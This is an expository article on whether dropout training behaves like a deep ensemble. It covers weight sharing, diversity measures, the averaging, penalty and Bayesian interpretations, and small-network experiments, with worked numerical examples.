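# Random subnetworks and deep ensembles: how far training with changing masks works like an ensemble

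## Masks, subnetworks and ensembles: the claim and its terms

Dropout trains a neural network by switching off a random part of it at every training step. Geoffrey Hinton and four colleagues at the University of Toronto introduced it in 2012 to reduce overfitting, which occurs when a large network fits accidents of its training data that do not recur in new data. They also proposed an interpretation that is still common, that a network trained this way is in effect an ensemble, a very large collection of smaller networks that predict by averaging their outputs.

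The interpretation matters because an ordinary ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, usually does better than any one of them but takes several times the compute. A single network that achieved the same result would avoid that extra compute. But the smaller networks inside a dropout network share their weights, and most of them are never trained directly, so it is far from obvious that they behave like separately trained networks.

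### One training step with a mask

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. A rectified linear unit, for instance, passes on a positive sum unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. For each example, the training algorithm runs the network, compares the output with the right answer and computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the error would change as each weight increases. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error.

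A mask is a list of zeros and ones, with one entry per unit (or, in some methods, per weight). A zero temporarily removes that unit and its incoming and outgoing connections, leaving a subnetwork. Dropout draws a new random mask for each training example, keeping each unit independently with a fixed keep probability. In *Dropout* (2014), Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues often got the best results by keeping half of the hidden units (those between input and output) and 80% of the inputs.

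A toy network with two inputs, three hidden rectified linear units and one linear output unit illustrates the procedure. The hidden units have incoming weights of (0.5, 0.5), (1, −0.25) and (0, 0.5), so on the input (1, 2) they produce 1.5, 0.5 and 1. The output unit weights these values by 1, 2 and 1, so the full network outputs 3.5. Suppose the correct output is 3.

1. Draw the mask. With a keep probability of 0.5 this takes three coin flips. Say they give (1, 0, 1), which removes the middle hidden unit.
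2. Run the subnetwork. It outputs 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, which is 0.5 too low.
3. Update the active weights. With half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.05, the two active output weights rise from 1 to 1.0375 and 1.025, and the four weights that feed the active hidden units rise a little too. The subnetwork now outputs 2.84. The three weights attached to the middle unit played no part in the output, so their gradient is zero and they stay where they were.

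In practice the algorithm processes examples in small batches and gives each example its own mask. It then averages the gradients over the batch, counting an example's gradient as zero for any weight its mask removed.

Three hidden units allow 2³ = 8 masks, and so eight subnetworks. The step above trained one of them and changed five others, because those five use at least one of the updated weights. The subnetwork with mask (1, 1, 0) never ran, yet its output on this input went from 2.5 to 2.69. This is weight sharing, the main difference between a dropout network and a collection of separate networks.

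A network with n units has 2ⁿ subnetworks, or about 10³⁰¹ for 1,000 units. A training run that goes through 60,000 images 1,000 times draws only 60 million masks, so nearly every subnetwork gets its weights entirely from steps that trained other subnetworks.

### Deep ensembles

The standard of comparison is the deep ensemble. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave the recipe that most later work follows. Start M copies of one architecture from different random weights, train each on the whole training set with the examples in a different random order, and average the probabilities they predict:

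p(y | x) = (1/M) · [p₁(y | x) + … + p_M(y | x)]

Here x is the input and y a possible class. If five networks give the class "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the ensemble gives it the average, 0.74. Five was the recommended default for M. The recipe also included an optional step, training on slightly perturbed inputs chosen to raise the error, which later comparisons often omit.

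Older ensemble methods did more to make their members differ. In bagging, each member trains on its own resample of the data, drawn with replacement. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their networks worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples, and neural networks tend to perform better with more data. Resampling is also less necessary for neural networks, because their loss has many local optima and different random starts lead to different ones.

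Dropout can be interpreted as training an ensemble of networks that share parameters. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues cited this interpretation as a motive for testing deep ensembles, whose networks do not share parameters.

### Where the claim comes from

*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), which introduced dropout, gives two explanations of why it works. The first is that dropout prevents co-adaptation. In an ordinary network, a unit can become useful only in combination with a few specific other units, and that combination fits the training set but fails on other data. Dropout removes half the units at random, so each unit has to be useful alongside many different sets of other units. The second explanation is averaging. Dropout trains a different network on almost every training case, which makes it an extreme form of bagging.

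Srivastava and colleagues developed both explanations. For the first, they offered an analogy with conspiracies, in which ten plots of five people each are more likely to cause havoc than one plot that needs fifty people to play their parts correctly. For the second, they described a network with n units as a collection of 2ⁿ subnetworks that share weights extensively. They proposed approximating the average of all these subnetworks by running the full network once with its weights multiplied by the keep probability, a method called weight scaling. Their results made both explanations worth taking seriously. On the MNIST handwritten digits, the error rate was 1.60% for the best comparable network without dropout, 1.35% with dropout, and 0.95% with dropout and other changes. The architectures also differed, so dropout does not account for all of the improvement.

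In *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*, Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013) listed several ways in which dropout differs from bagging. Bagged models have separate parameters and are each trained until they perform well, whereas dropout's subnetworks share parameters and most never receive a gradient step. Bagging also computes an arithmetic mean of the predictions explicitly, while dropout's weight scaling approximates a geometric mean, which multiplies the M predictions, takes the M-th root and rescales the results to sum to one. They added that it was unclear whether model averaging was the important effect, or whether the benefit came from units that learn to work in many contexts.

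The claim under test has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that a network trained with changing masks can be described as an ensemble of its subnetworks, which is true by construction and of little use to a practitioner. The strong form is that such a network behaves like an ensemble of separately trained networks, and that this explains its gains. Only the strong form gives a reason to use dropout in place of a deep ensemble.

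### How long a mask lasts

Dropout draws a new mask for every example, but a mask can be kept for longer, and how long it is kept has a large effect on what the subnetworks can learn.

When every example gets a new mask, no subnetwork is trained for long enough to develop independently. Each step adjusts the shared weights to suit the current mask, and over many steps the weights reach a compromise that works tolerably under most masks. At test time, one can use either weight scaling or MC dropout (Monte Carlo dropout), which keeps the random masks on and averages the predictions from several of them. MC dropout can also be interpreted as approximate Bayesian inference.

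A mask can instead change slowly. In dynamic sparse training, the network keeps most of its weights at zero and occasionally drops some connections and grows others. Each subnetwork lasts for many steps before changing slightly, so any ensemble would consist of subnetworks from different points in training.

The remaining option is to give each member one mask that stays fixed through training and testing. The number of members is then small, and each is a specific network that trains for a full run. The members may have separate weights, as in an experiment by Warde-Farley and colleagues that gave each of several hundred independent networks its own mask. They may also be parts of one larger network. *Ex uno plures* (2021), for example, splits a high-capacity network into subnetworks and trains them one after another, which saves storage at test time but not training time.

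Recent taxonomies make much the same distinction. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) group MC dropout with methods that sample from one trained network at prediction time. They group deep ensembles and Masksembles, a fixed-mask method, with methods that have explicit members. They find that the strongest uncertainty estimates come only from explicit members that span the full network, though having such members does not guarantee the strongest estimates, as the BatchEnsemble results below show.

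### Why the members have to differ

Averaging identical predictors achieves nothing, and averaging nearly identical ones achieves nearly nothing. The mathematics is short. Imagine repeating the whole procedure many times, with new training data and new random choices, and recording what each of M predictors outputs for one fixed test input. Let each predictor's output have variance s² across the repeats, and let any two have correlation r. The variance of their sum is the sum of M variances, each s², and M(M − 1) covariances, each r s². Dividing by M² gives the variance of the average:

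Var = r s² + (1 − r) s² / M

Adding members shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged, so the correlation sets a floor on the variance of the average. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman derive this for decision trees in *Random Forests*, a chapter of their textbook on statistical learning. The table gives the variance of the average as a multiple of s².

| Members | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
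|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.901 |
| unlimited | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Averaging five members with a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance to 0.6 s², while averaging a hundred members with a correlation of 0.9 reduces it only to 0.901 s². Even two members at 0.5 give a lower variance, 0.75 s², than any number of members at 0.9. Dropout's 2ⁿ subnetworks therefore don't by themselves show that it reduces variance much, because that depends on their correlation r.

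*Random Forests* notes that r is the correlation across repeats of the whole procedure, including the draw of the training data. Once the data are fixed, the trees of a forest are independent random draws, so their conditional covariance is zero. Likewise, random masks applied to one trained network are independent, and averaging the predictions of a thousand masked subnetworks removes nearly all the noise that comes from the choice of mask. It does not reduce errors caused by the weights they share. Weight sharing therefore contributes a source of correlation to r that separately trained networks do not have.

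Separately trained networks in a deep ensemble are probably correlated too, since they share a training set. O'Connell (2026), in *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures*, proves an exact version of the floor for forests and traces it to two causes: the trees reuse the same training outcomes, and independently grown trees discover similar structure in the data. The realistic comparison is therefore between a moderate r and a higher one.

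The formula covers only variance. *Ensemble deep learning* (Ganaie, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives the fuller decomposition for squared error, which includes the members' average bias as a separate term that averaging does not reduce. If masks make every subnetwork err in the same direction, averaging over more masks will not remove that shared error.

Differences between members also matter for uncertainty estimates, because disagreement between members is the usual sign of uncertainty in an ensemble. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which concerns networks used in place of engineering simulations, points out that members that converge to highly correlated solutions give narrow uncertainty estimates even where their shared prediction is wrong.

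### Measuring difference, and measuring probabilities

Nobody can rerun the world to measure r for a large network, so researchers use substitutes that they can compute on a test set.

Prediction disagreement is the share of test examples on which two members predict different classes. This measure is simple but misleading on its own because inaccurate models disagree a lot. A model that guesses at random among ten classes disagrees with any other on about 90% of examples but adds nothing useful to an ensemble. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, therefore divide disagreement by the error rate of the member they compare with the reference network. Two networks that are each 95% accurate and disagree on 6% of examples score 1.2. Two that are each 60% accurate and disagree on 30% score only 0.75, although their raw disagreement is five times as high.

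Diversity should be read together with accuracy because, for squared error, the ensemble's error exactly equals the average error of its members minus their average squared distance from the ensemble's prediction, called the ambiguity. If the truth is 1 and two members predict 0.9 and 0.5, their errors are 0.01 and 0.25, with an average of 0.13. The ensemble predicts 0.7, each member lies 0.2 away from it, the ambiguity is 0.04, and the ensemble's error is 0.13 − 0.04 = 0.09. Greater ambiguity therefore helps only if the members' average error grows by less. Zhang, Dalca and Sabuncu (2019), in *Confidence Calibration for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Structured Dropout*, use this identity to analyse dropout and note that removing more units makes the subnetworks more diverse but less accurate. Outside classification, *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) trained ensembles of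 diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, on different subsets of the data to make them more diverse, and concluded that more diversity alone was not enough to improve the ensemble.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares members' predicted probabilities instead of their winning classes, so it captures differences that disagreement misses. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) defines it as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions, where entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. With two classes, if one member gives the first class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, they choose the same answer, so their disagreement is zero, but their divergence is 0.06. If they give it 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.37.

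Inter-rater agreement, written κ, measures how far members get the same examples right and wrong, compared with what chance would produce at their accuracy. Lower values mean more diversity. If two members are each right on 90 of 100 images and miss the same ten, κ is 1. If they share only one miss, the average for independent errors, κ is 0. Two members that give different wrong answers for the same image count as agreeing, because κ depends only on whether each answer is right.

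Two further measures assess the predicted probabilities, and lower is better for both. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.11 and a probability of 0.01 contributes 4.6. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If a model is 90% confident on a group of images and right on 80% of them, the gap for that group is 0.1. ECE can be low for a useless model, such as one that always predicts the overall class frequencies. That model would have a poor NLL, so it is useful to report both measures.

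In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) apply the full set of measures to BatchEnsemble, which keeps one shared weight matrix per layer and gives each member only its own small vectors to rescale the rows and columns. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, its accuracy was 93.8%, against 94.1% for a single network and 95.2% for a deep ensemble. Its NLL was 0.230, close to the single network's 0.237 and far from the deep ensemble's 0.152. A likely reason is that its members' predictions differed much less, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.002 against 0.037 for the deep ensemble. The test used a modest network and a short training run, and BatchEnsemble's inventors had reported better results with larger networks. Still, on these figures BatchEnsemble behaves much like a single model despite its ensemble architecture. Dropout could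 turn out the same way, depending on the answers to three questions.

- Does one run of the full network, with scaled weights, approximate the average of its subnetworks? It could do so perfectly and still gain nothing, if the subnetworks all predict the same thing.
- Do the subnetworks differ as much as independently trained networks do, at comparable accuracy?
- Is averaging what produces the benefit? Dropout might improve a network by making its units more robust, in which case the gain would remain even if the subnetworks hardly differed.

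## Theory: dropout as averaging, as a penalty and as Bayesian inference

Researchers have analysed dropout as an average over subnetworks, as a penalty on large weights, and as approximate Bayesian inference. The three analyses start from the same training algorithm and mostly agree on the mathematics, but they imply different purposes for the masks. If dropout works by averaging, the masks are there to train many subnetworks, whereas if it works as a penalty, they are an indirect way to compute a term that could be added to a single model's loss.

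### One pass as an average over all masks

The simplest case is a linear unit, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs. A random mask keeps each term of the sum with probability p, the keep probability, so the average over all masks is p times the full sum. A single pass with every weight multiplied by p gives exactly this average. In *The Dropout Learning Algorithm*, Baldi and Sadowski (2014) extend this result to linear networks of any depth. This works because masks in different layers are independent, and the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages.

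Classifiers usually end in a softmax layer, which computes one weighted sum per class (the class's logit), exponentiates it, and divides by the total over classes to get probabilities. For a single softmax layer, weight scaling also computes an exact average, but a geometric one. Let mask m have probability P(m), let z_c(m) be the logit of class c under that mask, and let Z(m) be the sum of the exponentiated logits. The subnetwork's probability for class c is

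p_c(m) = exp(z_c(m)) / Z(m)

The geometric mean over masks raises each of these to the power P(m) and multiplies them together:

G_c = exp(Σ_m P(m) z_c(m)) / Π_m Z(m)^P(m)

Rescaling the G_c to sum to one cancels the denominator, which is the same for every class, and leaves the softmax of the average logits. Each logit is a linear sum, so its average over masks equals the logit computed with the weights multiplied by p. This proves the claim for any number of classes and any keep probability.

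A small example has two classes, two inputs that both equal 1, weights of 2 and 1, and a keep probability of 0.5. With two classes, the softmax reduces to the logistic function of one logit z, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The four masks are equally likely.

| Inputs kept | Logit | Probability of class A | Probability of class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| second only | 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
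| first only | 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| both | 3 | 0.953 | 0.047 |

The geometric means of the last two columns are 0.744 and 0.166, which sum to 0.910. Dividing 0.744 by 0.910 gives class A a probability of 0.818. Weight scaling gives the same result in one step, because the halved weights produce a logit of 1.5 and σ(1.5) = 0.818. The arithmetic mean of the four class A probabilities is 0.766. Deep ensembles use the arithmetic mean, so weight scaling does not compute a deep ensemble's average even where it gives the normalized geometric mean exactly.

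As *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* points out, the geometric mean guarantees that the scaled network gives the correct class a higher log-probability than its subnetworks do on average, unless they all predict the same thing. If class A is correct in the example, the subnetworks' average log-probability is ln 0.744 = −0.295 and the scaled network's is ln 0.818 = −0.201. The scaled network's gain of 0.094 is −ln 0.910, where 0.910 is the total from the previous paragraph. That total would be 1 if the four subnetworks agreed, and it falls as they diverge, so the gain measures how much they disagree.

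This guarantee is weak, though, because a typical subnetwork is a damaged copy of the full network, and one of the four here receives no inputs at all. It also does not compare the scaled network with one trained without dropout. The identity holds for any weights, so even an ordinary softmax classifier trained without masks is, after scaling, the geometric mean of its own subnetworks. The ensemble of a single softmax layer is equivalent to another softmax layer of the same size, so it cannot represent more than an ordinary one. If dropout improves such a model, it must be because training with masks produces different weights.

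### Why hidden layers make the average approximate

The result still holds with one hidden layer, provided the masks act only on that layer's outputs, because only a sum and a softmax follow. It fails once masked values pass through a further nonlinear layer. For example, a rectified linear unit might have two inputs of 1 and weights of 1 and −1. The four possible masks give it sums of 0, 1, −1 and 0, so its outputs are 0, 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25. With halved weights the sum is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the unit outputs 0. Averaging the outputs of a nonlinear function generally gives a different value from applying the function to the average input, and each later layer receives the previous layer's error in its input.

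For networks of logistic units, Baldi and Sadowski, in *Understanding Dropout* (2013), break the computation into three steps that repeat at each unit:

1. Replace the unit's average output over all subnetworks by the normalised geometric mean of its outputs.
2. Compute that geometric mean by applying the logistic function to the unit's average input. This step is exact, and apart from constant functions the logistic function is the only one for which it is.
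3. Compute the average input from the average outputs of the layer below, with each weight multiplied by its keep probability. This step is exact too, because sums are linear.

All of the error therefore comes from the first step. To second order, the true average minus the geometric mean is V(1 − 2E)/(1 − 2V), where E is the unit's average output and V is the variance of its output across subnetworks. The formula comes from an expansion around 0.5, so it is only a rough guide when outputs lie far from that value. In the example above, V is 0.030 and the formula gives −0.017, while the actual gap is −0.051. Baldi and Sadowski checked the formula on a digit classifier with four hidden layers of 1,200 units, drawing 10,000 random masks for a fixed input. It was accurate, and the gap between the true average and the scaled network's activity grew very slowly from layer to layer. Warde-Farley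 and colleagues also found weight scaling to be accurate in small networks of rectified linear units, using an exhaustive test described in the next section.

This dependence on V means that weight scaling works best when a unit's output hardly changes from one subnetwork to another, which is when there is least to gain from averaging. In the example, raising the keep probability from 0.5 to 0.8 makes the subnetworks more alike and shrinks the gap between the scaled prediction and the arithmetic mean from 0.051 to 0.029 (0.917 against 0.888). So if the full network closely approximates its ensemble, that is weak evidence that the ensemble is good, and may even be evidence that it is not.

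### Dropout as a penalty on the weights

In linear regression, one can work out exactly which weights dropout favors. Suppose there are n examples, with inputs x_ij and targets y_i, and dropout multiplies each input by m_ij/p, where m_ij is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Dividing by p during training has the same purpose as scaling the weights at test time.

1. The average of m_ij/p is 1, so the average of the masked prediction is the ordinary prediction, Σ_j w_j x_ij.
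2. The variance of m_ij/p is p(1 − p)/p² = (1 − p)/p. The masks are independent, so the variance of the masked prediction is (1 − p)/p · Σ_j w_j² x_ij².
3. The expected squared error of a random prediction is the squared error of its average plus its variance. Summing over the examples gives

Expected loss = Σ_i (y_i − Σ_j w_j x_ij)² + (1 − p)/p · Σ_j w_j² ‖X_j‖²

Here ‖X_j‖² is the squared norm of column j, the sum of x_ij² over the examples. Training with dropout amounts to minimising the ordinary squared error plus a penalty on squared weights. The formula contains no masks, so one can solve for the minimum directly. This is a form of ridge regression, which adds λ Σ_j w_j² to the squared error for some chosen λ. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) describes it as ridge regression after normalising each column.

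Baldi and Sadowski derive the same penalty for the unscaled weights w, with p(1 − p) in place of (1 − p)/p, and conclude that p = 0.5 regularises most. Substituting v = pw turns one version into the other. But the model predicts with v, and the penalty factor on v keeps rising as p falls, from 0.25 at p = 0.8 to 1 at p = 0.5 and 4 at p = 0.2.

The penalty also explains, without any averaging of models, how dropout discourages co-adaptation. Suppose one input column of squared norm 1 matches the target perfectly, and p = 0.5. The loss is (1 − w)² + w², so the best weight is 0.5, half the weight that fits the data exactly. If the model instead has k identical copies of that column, each with its own mask, the best solution puts 1/(k + 1) on each, for a total of k/(k + 1), which is 0.91 with ten copies. The loss is lower when the model spreads its prediction over many interchangeable inputs,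 which is the behaviour Hinton and colleagues hoped for.

For logistic regression the penalty is no longer an exact sum of squares, but Wager and colleagues show that it still does not depend on the labels. A good quadratic approximation is

½ · (1 − p)/p · Σ_i Σ_j π_i(1 − π_i) x_ij² w_j²

where π_i is the predicted probability for example i. A large weight costs nothing on examples where its input is zero, and little on examples where the model is confident. Dropout should therefore suit inputs that are rare but informative, such as unusual words in a document. Wager and colleagues built a simulation to check this, with 50 informative inputs, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless inputs that were always active. On test examples where an informative input was active, dropout reached 73% accuracy against 66% for an ordinary squared penalty. Over all test examples the figures were 55%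 and 53%, since most examples contained no signal to find.

Two of their other results are more direct evidence on whether averaging is what helps. Training with the quadratic penalty instead of masks gave results similar to those of real dropout. Because the penalty needs no labels, they could also estimate it from unlabelled documents, which consistently improved on plain dropout in document classification. For these models, then, the masks are a way to estimate a penalty, and training without them can work as well or better.

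It is not clear how far this carries over to deep networks. Baldi and Sadowski find an approximate version for a single logistic unit. *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization* covers deep linear networks with squared loss, where the penalty is closely related to the squared nuclear norm of the map the network computes. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and penalising it favours low-rank maps. In a deep nonlinear network, the first step of the derivation fails because the average masked output no longer equals the output of the full network. The linear regression result is therefore not enough to draw conclusions about ImageNet classifiers.

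### An ensemble that matches a penalised model

Averaging is still relevant despite the penalty result. LeJeune, Javadi and Baraniuk (2019) show in *The Implicit Regularization of Ordinary Least Squares Ensembles* that a real ensemble, whose members share no parameters, can perform exactly as well as the best penalised model.

Each member is an ordinary least-squares regression, with no penalty, fitted to a random subset of the inputs. It has a weight of zero for the inputs it does not use. The ensemble averages the members' weights, which for linear models is the same as averaging their predictions. If one tunes the share of inputs that each member uses, the expected error of a large ensemble equals that of ridge regression with the best λ. No linear predictor does better in this setting. The theorem rests on several assumptions:

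- The inputs are independent Gaussian variables with equal variance, and the true weights are Gaussian too.
- The numbers of examples and inputs both go to infinity with a fixed ratio between them, and so does the number of members.
- Each member uses fewer inputs than there are examples, so its least-squares fit is unique.

Their formulas can be worked out for a case with as many inputs as examples, where the signal and the noise in the targets both have variance 1. Always predicting zero then has an expected squared error of 1, not counting the noise in new observations. With the best share of inputs per member, 38%, an average of k members has an error of 0.62 + 1/k. A single member therefore has an error of 1.62, which is worse than predicting zero, while five reach 0.82 and a hundred reach 0.63. Ridge regression with the best λ reaches 0.62 with one model.

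LeJeune and colleagues show that dropout corresponds to fitting the ensemble members jointly, with one shared set of weights, whereas the ensemble fits each member separately. With inputs of this kind, the dropout penalty becomes an ordinary ridge penalty. In the example, a keep probability of 0.5 makes that penalty optimal, so the error is again 0.62. In this setting, averaging many poor independent models and training one model with masks work equally well, so test error alone can't distinguish them.

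The assumptions are restrictive. When the inputs are correlated or differ in scale, dropout with a uniform keep probability no longer matches ridge regression, and LeJeune and colleagues leave open whether the ensemble still does. Modern neural networks usually have far more parameters than training examples, which violates the last assumption in the list. The result is best taken as proof that the averaging and penalty accounts can both be true of the same problem, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence against the other.

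### Masks as samples from a posterior

Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution over the weights, uses the data to update it to a posterior, and predicts by averaging over the posterior. The spread of predictions across the posterior reflects the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data. For neural networks the posterior is intractable, so practitioners often use variational inference, which searches a simpler family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior.

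Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, choose a family that consists of masked networks. Each layer has a learned weight matrix M, and a sample from the distribution q keeps each column of M with probability p and sets it to zero otherwise. A column holds the outgoing weights of one unit, so a sample is just a subnetwork. Fitting q means minimising

−E_q[log p(Y | X, W)] + KL(q ‖ prior)

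The first term measures how badly the sampled weights W fit the training targets Y given the inputs X. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q lies from the prior. Estimating the first term with one random mask per example gives the usual dropout loss. The second term approximately reduces to weight decay, a standard penalty on squared weights. Training a network with weight decay and with dropout before every weight layer therefore carries out this inference. The underlying model is a deep Gaussian process, a probabilistic model that composes random functions in layers.

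In practice, the Bayesian interpretation lets researchers use MC dropout to estimate uncertainty as the variance of the predictions across masks plus a constant for noise in the data. Gal and Ghahramani acknowledge that averaging those predictions was already familiar as model averaging, and they add an interpretation of the spread. In the softmax example, the four subnetworks' probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.17, which on the Bayesian account measures uncertainty about the weights.

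### Objections to the Bayesian account

A posterior should narrow as evidence accumulates, and Gillis and Trappenberg note that with infinite data the uncertainty about the weights vanishes. The spread of MC dropout need not behave this way. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), prove that duplicating the whole dataset leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, because the training objective is an average over examples and copying every example does not change it. A learner that relies on dropout for its uncertainty is therefore just as uncertain with a thousand copies of the data as with one.

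A model with one input shows that dropout's spread need not shrink with more data. Suppose the input is always 1, the targets average 2, and p = 0.5. Without weight decay, the loss per example is (2 − w)² + w² plus a constant for the noise. This loss is smallest at w = 1. The sampled predictions are then 0 or 2 with equal probability, so their standard deviation is 1 whether there are ten thousand examples or ten million. A Bayesian regression with noise of variance 1 would have a standard deviation of about 0.01 after ten thousand examples. Redundant inputs would narrow dropout's spread, as in the earlier example of copied columns.

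Osband and colleagues concede that their lemma is somewhat contrived. One reply is that it holds the regulariser fixed, whereas in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation weight decay weakens as the dataset grows. That changes the learned weights, but the masks still remove units at the same rate. A better reply is to learn the dropout rate from the data, as the later concrete dropout method does. Osband and colleagues accept that this improves the approximation in the limit, but say it comes with no guarantee on how fast it converges or how large the error is. Poor agreement with a Bayesian ideal is not unique to dropout. Osband and colleagues also fault ordinary ensembles for having no source of uncertainty beyond the observed data, and propose adding a fixed random network to each member.

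A second objection is that all the samples come from a single set of matrices M. Gal and Ghahramani call q highly multi-modal because each column is either zero or at its learned value, and the combinations form many separate points. The modes that matter for deep ensembles, however, are the separate solutions that different random starts lead to, and Gillis and Trappenberg find that kind of diversity only in methods whose explicit members span the full network. Training also discourages subnetworks from specialising, because the first term of the objective averages the log-likelihood over all masks, so every commonly drawn subnetwork has to fit the training data reasonably well by itself.

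The spread also depends on which masks one samples. In *Dropout Strikes Back*, Tsymbalov, Fedyanin and Panov (2020) treat a trained dropout network as an ensemble indexed by its masks and ask which masks give the best uncertainty estimates. Many units in a layer are highly correlated, so random masks often differ only in which of several near-duplicates they keep. On one regression dataset, MC dropout needed more than 100 passes to converge. Without retraining, masks chosen to keep dissimilar units gave better log-likelihoods on several regression datasets, often with only ten passes. This improvement is easy to explain if the subnetworks are ensemble members that one may select, but harder to explain if the original masks already gave samples from an approximate posterior, since there would then be no obvious reason to replace them.

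### How much two subnetworks share

None of these accounts establishes how different the subnetworks are, but counting masks gives some idea of what to expect. With 1,000 units, there are about 10³⁰¹ possible masks, and training on 60 million examples samples almost none of them. When p is 0.8, the masks are not equally likely, but nearly all draws still come from a set of roughly 10²¹⁷, far too many to cover.

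Individual weights are thoroughly trained even though almost none of the subnetworks is. A weight between two units that can both be dropped is active when both are kept, which has probability p². At p = 0.5, it is active in a quarter of the examples, or 15 million in a run of that length.

The same p² measures the overlap between members, since it is the chance that a weight active in one subnetwork is also active in another, independently drawn one. If only one end of the weight can be dropped, as with a weight into the output layer, the chance is p.

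| Keep probability | Units kept, of 1,000 | Share of one subnetwork's weights also active in another | Penalty factor (1 − p)/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 900 | 81% | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 800 | 64% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 25% | 1 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 4% | 4 |

Lowering p reduces the overlap between subnetworks but also makes them smaller, because p² is both the share of its weights that one subnetwork has in common with another and the share of the full network's weights that it keeps. At p = 0.5, two subnetworks share a quarter of their weights, and each has a quarter of the full network's weights. At p = 0.2, they share almost none, but each has only 4% of the full network's weights, and the penalty is sixteen times as strong as at p = 0.8. Members of a deep ensemble share no weights and each keep the full network, which is not possible with dropout at any value of p.

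Random masks also almost never produce fully separate members. The chance that two masks over 1,000 units have no unit in common is about 10⁻¹²⁵ at p = 0.5. Pairing a mask with its complement would force the separation, since each unit would belong to exactly one of the two subnetworks. Between hidden layers, each subnetwork would have about a quarter of the weights. The remaining half connect units of one subnetwork to units of the other and would go unused.

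## Controlled experiments in small networks

The mathematics does not determine how much of dropout's benefit comes from averaging, weight sharing or noise during training. Warde-Farley and colleagues tried to separate these effects in 2013. They computed the exact average over all subnetworks in networks small enough to allow it, trained an ensemble of masked networks that share no weights, and trained networks with dropout's masks but a different objective. They concluded that dropout is an extremely effective ensemble method. Their measurements are careful, but most are also consistent with dropout working by changing the weights that training finds.

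### Averaging over every mask

For the exact averages, each network had two hidden layers of 10 rectified linear units each and a single logistic output. Dropout acted only on the hidden units, with a keep probability of 0.5, so all 2²⁰ masks (about a million) were equally likely. Of the seven two-class tasks, four were to distinguish two handwritten digits, such as 1 and 7, and two were to distinguish two types of forest cover. The last task was artificial: the network had to learn from 100 training points whether a point in a square lay inside a diamond.

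Warde-Farley and colleagues trained 50 networks per task, each with randomly chosen hyperparameters (settings such as step size, fixed before training). They then ran every test example through all 2²⁰ subnetworks of each network. Averaging the subnetworks' inputs to the output unit gives the exact geometric mean of their predictions, which weight scaling only approximates in these networks. The scaled network and the exact geometric mean had very similar error rates. The difference was not significant on any task under a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired results by rank.

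They also compared the geometric mean with the arithmetic mean. The test errors differed by at most 0.75 percentage points, and outside the artificial task the relative difference rarely exceeded 20%. That is small but not always negligible, since a 20% relative difference would turn an error rate of 1% into 1.2%.

Enumeration removes all sampling error, which no experiment on a large network can do. But these results are error rates, which depend only on the winning class, so they would be the same for the probabilities of 0.818 and 0.766 in the earlier softmax example. Warde-Farley and colleagues also used the scaled network's validation error to decide when to stop training, which may have slightly favoured weight scaling. Experiments with twenty hidden units can't show how the approximation behaves across many layers, or whether the subnetworks of a large network differ enough for their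 average to be worth computing.

### Weight scaling in larger networks

Tests on larger networks have given mixed results. In *Maxout Networks* (2013), which introduced units that output the largest of several weighted sums, scaling the weights by half gave a lower test error than averaging over sampled masks. Two papers from 2015 found the opposite. *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* put dropout after every weight layer of a small image classifier, and averaging over masks did better than weight scaling. In *Bayesian SegNet*, a network that labels each pixel of a street scene, averaging overtook weight scaling after about 6 masks and stopped improving after about 40. *Dropout with Expectation-linear Regularization* (2016) still called the quality of the weight-scaling approximation "largely unknown".

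In *Pushing the bounds of dropout*, Melis, Blundell and colleagues (2018) varied only how their trained networks made predictions. On MNIST, the scaled network had a validation NLL of 0.070, against 0.088 for the geometric mean over masks and 0.100 for the arithmetic mean. Here the scaled network outperformed the averages rather than closely approximating them.

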